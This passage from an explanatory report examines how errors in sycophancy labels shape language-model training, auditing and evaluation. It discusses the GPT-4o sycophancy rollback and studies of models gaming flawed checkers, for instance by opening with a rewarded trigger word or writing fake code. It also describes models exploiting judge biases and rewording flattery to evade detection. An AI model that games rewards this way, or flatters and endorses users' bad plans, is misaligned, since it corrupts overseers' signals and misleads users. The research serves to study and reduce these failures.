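Missing a fifth of the unsupported tokens and wrongly marking a fifth of the supported ones both reduce J by 0.2, but the wrong marks did far more damage, leaving the Q-Score slightly below that of the untrained model. Before training, only 2.77 per cent of tokens in an average response were unsupported. In a response of 1,000 tokens with 28 unsupported and, say, 500 supported, missing a fifth of the unsupported tokens removes about six penalties, while wrongly marking a fifth of the supported ones adds 100.

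False alarms are therefore a serious problem for sycophancy too, and the problem grows as training succeeds. If the model in the example learns to write only 10 sycophantic sentences per 1,000, the same labeller will correctly flag 8 of them and wrongly flag about 40 others, so about 83 per cent of the penalties will be mistaken.

Penalising whole claims also caused problems, which complicates the advice on guidelines. Annotators can agree more easily on endorsement if they mark whole sentences, but penalising every word of "Breaking even in a month is realistic" also discourages the model from mentioning when a shop will break even. Annotators could still mark the whole sentence if the developer used it to make an edited pair instead of penalising its words.

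### Errors that training exploits

The calculation changes if the labeller's errors follow a pattern. Suppose 100 of the 950 innocent sentences are warm remarks such as "That sounds like a hard decision", and all 38 false alarms fall on them. The miss rate, the false-alarm rate and J are the same as before, but warm sentences now have an average penalty of 0.38 and other innocent sentences have none. Collecting more data would make the estimate of that penalty more precise but wouldn't reduce it.

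A model can also reduce its penalties by changing the wrong behaviour. It avoids 40 of the 78 penalties if it stops being sycophantic, and almost as many, 38, if it drops all warmth but stays just as sycophantic.

Patterns in what the labeller misses are just as harmful. If the 10 sycophantic sentences it misses are soberly worded endorsements, the model can avoid every penalty for sycophancy by rewording the other 40 the same way. It will still write 50 sycophantic sentences per 1,000.

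Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such patterns on decimal sums, where they knew every correct answer. They compared random errors in the checker with planted ones. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word, and its accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code that output an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 64.3 per cent with "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent with "python", compared with 85.6 per cent for an accurate checker.

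A sycophantic sentence that the labeller misses is like a wrong answer that the checker accepts. If a labeller overlooks flattery phrased as a question, a model may start writing "Isn't that exactly how a founder should think?" The initial error rate doesn't show this risk, because the model can learn to produce the missed form much more often.

Wrongly flagging an innocent sentence is more like rejecting a correct answer. Egashira and colleagues found that rejecting correct answers in a certain format only delayed learning, because the model switched to another format. When the checker rejected English, models learned to answer in Chinese. That switch is harmless if only the correctness of the answer matters. But a chatbot that avoids warmth because it gets flagged has lost something users need, and a sycophancy score would not measure that loss. Pulipaka and colleagues call this the "paternalism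 trap". The models they tested tended to become cold and dismissive when instructed, rather than trained, to prioritise accuracy.

Models don't learn to exploit every flaw in a judge. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers planted eight biases in an LLM judge. Models in training learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

### The GPT-4o rollback

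User approval is a label with this kind of systematic error. Users may give a thumbs-up because a reply was useful or because it was pleasant to read. With hundreds of millions of users, accidental clicks average out, but any general preference for agreeable replies remains.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on the evening of 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

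OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

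This fits the calculation for endorsement, where a penalty works only if it outweighs the other rewards for agreeing. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment separating the effects of the changes, so the explanation doesn't show how much the clicks contributed.

The tests before release had the same weakness. Users in a small trial liked the new model, and it did well on the standard evaluations. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding one. A few reliably marked replies from each version might have shown the testers what felt wrong.

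### Pairs that don't need spans

Developers can also teach a reward model about a fault without asking anyone to locate it. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, structure (the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each fault, they had a language model rewrite a response to each of 100 questions to add the fault, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because the model had rewritten both versions, any quirks of rewriting would affect both.

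The sycophancy questions contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were mostly human-written questions about language technology, which call for specific answers.

The researchers measured how often a model preferred the faulty version, which they call skew, and how often its choice differed from the majority of three human judges, which they call miscalibration. They tested four open reward models and three LLM evaluators (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The LLM evaluators chose the sycophantic version far more often than people, who chose it about half the time. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the vagueness pairs.

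The reward models' training data explains part of this. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. The reward models seem to have exaggerated these patterns. In the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a fault and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

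To correct this, the researchers used GPT-4o to add the fault to the response people had rejected, in existing pairs where neither response had it. They then trained the reward models to prefer the chosen response to this new version. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the average difference in skew between models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

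| Fault | Change in miscalibration, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 (from 40.6 to 44.4) |
| Structure | +4.7 (from 12.6 to 17.3) |

The method was therefore a clear success for vagueness but not for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain the rise for sycophancy as overcorrection, because the reward models already preferred the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. The rise was about four pairs in 100, so it may be partly chance. Whether it counts as a failure is also debatable. If people choose flattery half the time, a reward model that always rejects flattery will differ from them half the time, and a developer may well want such a model.

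These pairs avoid disputes about boundaries because the developer knows which version contains the added fault, so nobody has to mark it. But what the fault looks like then depends on the rewriting model. The researchers' example of sycophancy begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and praises the user's "insightful question". A reward model trained on such text might learn to reject gushing but still accept a sober endorsement.

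The training pairs also don't isolate flattery well. GPT-4o added flattery to a response that people had already rejected, so a reward model could often choose correctly because of that response's other weaknesses. Pairing a chosen response with a flattering version of itself would make flattery the main difference between the two.

### Removing the compliment but not the endorsement

Praise is the easiest part of sycophancy to mark, so a project that kept only its most reliable labels would mainly penalise praise. In the candle-shop reply, that penalty would remove "What a brilliant and brave idea!" and leave "Breaking even in a month is realistic". The reply would look less sycophantic but give the user the same bad advice.

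Nobody seems to have tested this with penalties on spans, but related evidence makes it plausible. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* altered a model's internal activity to change how often it praised users, and its agreement with false claims hardly changed. However, the main experiment increased praise instead of reducing it, and training changes a model more broadly than this kind of intervention does.

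Prompting gives a similar result. Cheng and colleagues found that instructions could reduce emotional validation and indirect language more easily than moral endorsement or acceptance of the user's framing. GPT-4o challenged the framing more often when told to, but many of the challenges were superficial. A model might learn to write "It's worth questioning the forecast" and then proceed as if the forecast were sound.

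Discouraging endorsement can make models wrongly blame more people. Cheng and colleagues also asked models to judge Reddit posters' behaviour and added a request for direct advice, "even if critical". For the six models that this helped, the share of posters wrongly cleared fell from 48 to 26 per cent on average, but the share wrongly blamed rose from about 23 to 46 per cent. The models became more critical but not much better at telling who was at fault.

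A developer can reduce both risks by scoring praise and endorsement separately and including exchanges where the user is right. If praise falls but endorsement of false claims stays level, the training has changed only the model's tone. If agreement with correct claims also falls, the training has made the model contrary.

### How reliable labels must be for each use

No general threshold is available for these uses, and one kappa value would not suit them all. They depend on different properties of the labels:

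| Use | What it needs from the labels | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing preference data | Known error rates, similar for chosen and rejected responses | Errors create a difference that isn't there |
| Evaluating models | Error rates that stay the same from one model to the next | A change of style looks like an improvement |
| Training | Few errors that a model can learn to trigger or avoid | The model learns the labeller's habits |

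**Auditing** can tolerate many random errors because it needs only totals, so nobody has to know which flags were wrong. The labeller in the example flags 7.8 per cent of sentences when 5 per cent are sycophantic. If a carefully checked sample shows that it finds 80 per cent of sycophantic sentences and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the others, an auditor can calculate the true share as (0.078 − 0.04)/(0.80 − 0.04) = 0.05.

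Comparing chosen and rejected responses needs more care, because the labeller's error rate may differ between them. Suppose both are equally sycophantic, at 5 per cent of sentences, but the chosen responses are warmer, so the labeller wrongly flags 6 per cent of their non-sycophantic sentences, compared with 4 per cent in the rejected ones. The measured rate of sycophancy will then be 9.7 per cent in chosen responses and 7.8 per cent in rejected ones, which wrongly suggests that people reward flattery. Cheng and colleagues audited responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice and found more emotional validation and indirect language in the preferred responses, but no difference in how often they accepted the user's framing. Their labels measure validation, whether or not it was deserved, so the result alone doesn't show that people preferred sycophancy.

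Even an accurate audit of preference data may not help remove sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that discarding more than 70 per cent of a preference dataset did not reduce the sycophancy it produced. The researchers kept random subsets, so removing the most sycophantic examples might still work, but the result suggests that the cause is spread widely through the data. Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three open models and found that sycophancy was largely present before preference training. If that holds for other models, cleaning preference data can't prevent sycophancy, though better rewards may still reduce it.

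**Evaluation** needs labels whose error rates stay the same between models. If the share of sycophantic sentences falls from 5 to 3 per cent in a new version, the share this labeller flags will fall from 7.8 to 6.3 per cent. The flagged share would fall by the same amount if the true rate stayed at 5 per cent but the new version's flattery became subtler and the labeller caught only half of it. To tell these cases apart, people have to check a sample of the new version's text, including sentences the labeller did not flag.

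Training is the most demanding use, because the model keeps changing in response to the labels. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made a model worse than before training, and judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. Those figures don't apply to rare faults. The labeller in the example is 95.2 per cent accurate, but a labeller that never flagged anything would be 95 per cent accurate and teach the model nothing about sycophancy.

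A developer who penalizes flagged spans would do better to look at the labeller's miss rate and false-alarm rate separately, and at which sentences it gets wrong. These checks need repeating during training because the model's text changes as it learns. People should periodically mark a fresh sample of its replies without seeing the labeller's flags, and the developer should stop or revise the penalty if a growing share of the flags is on courtesy or if the missed sentences start to resemble one another.
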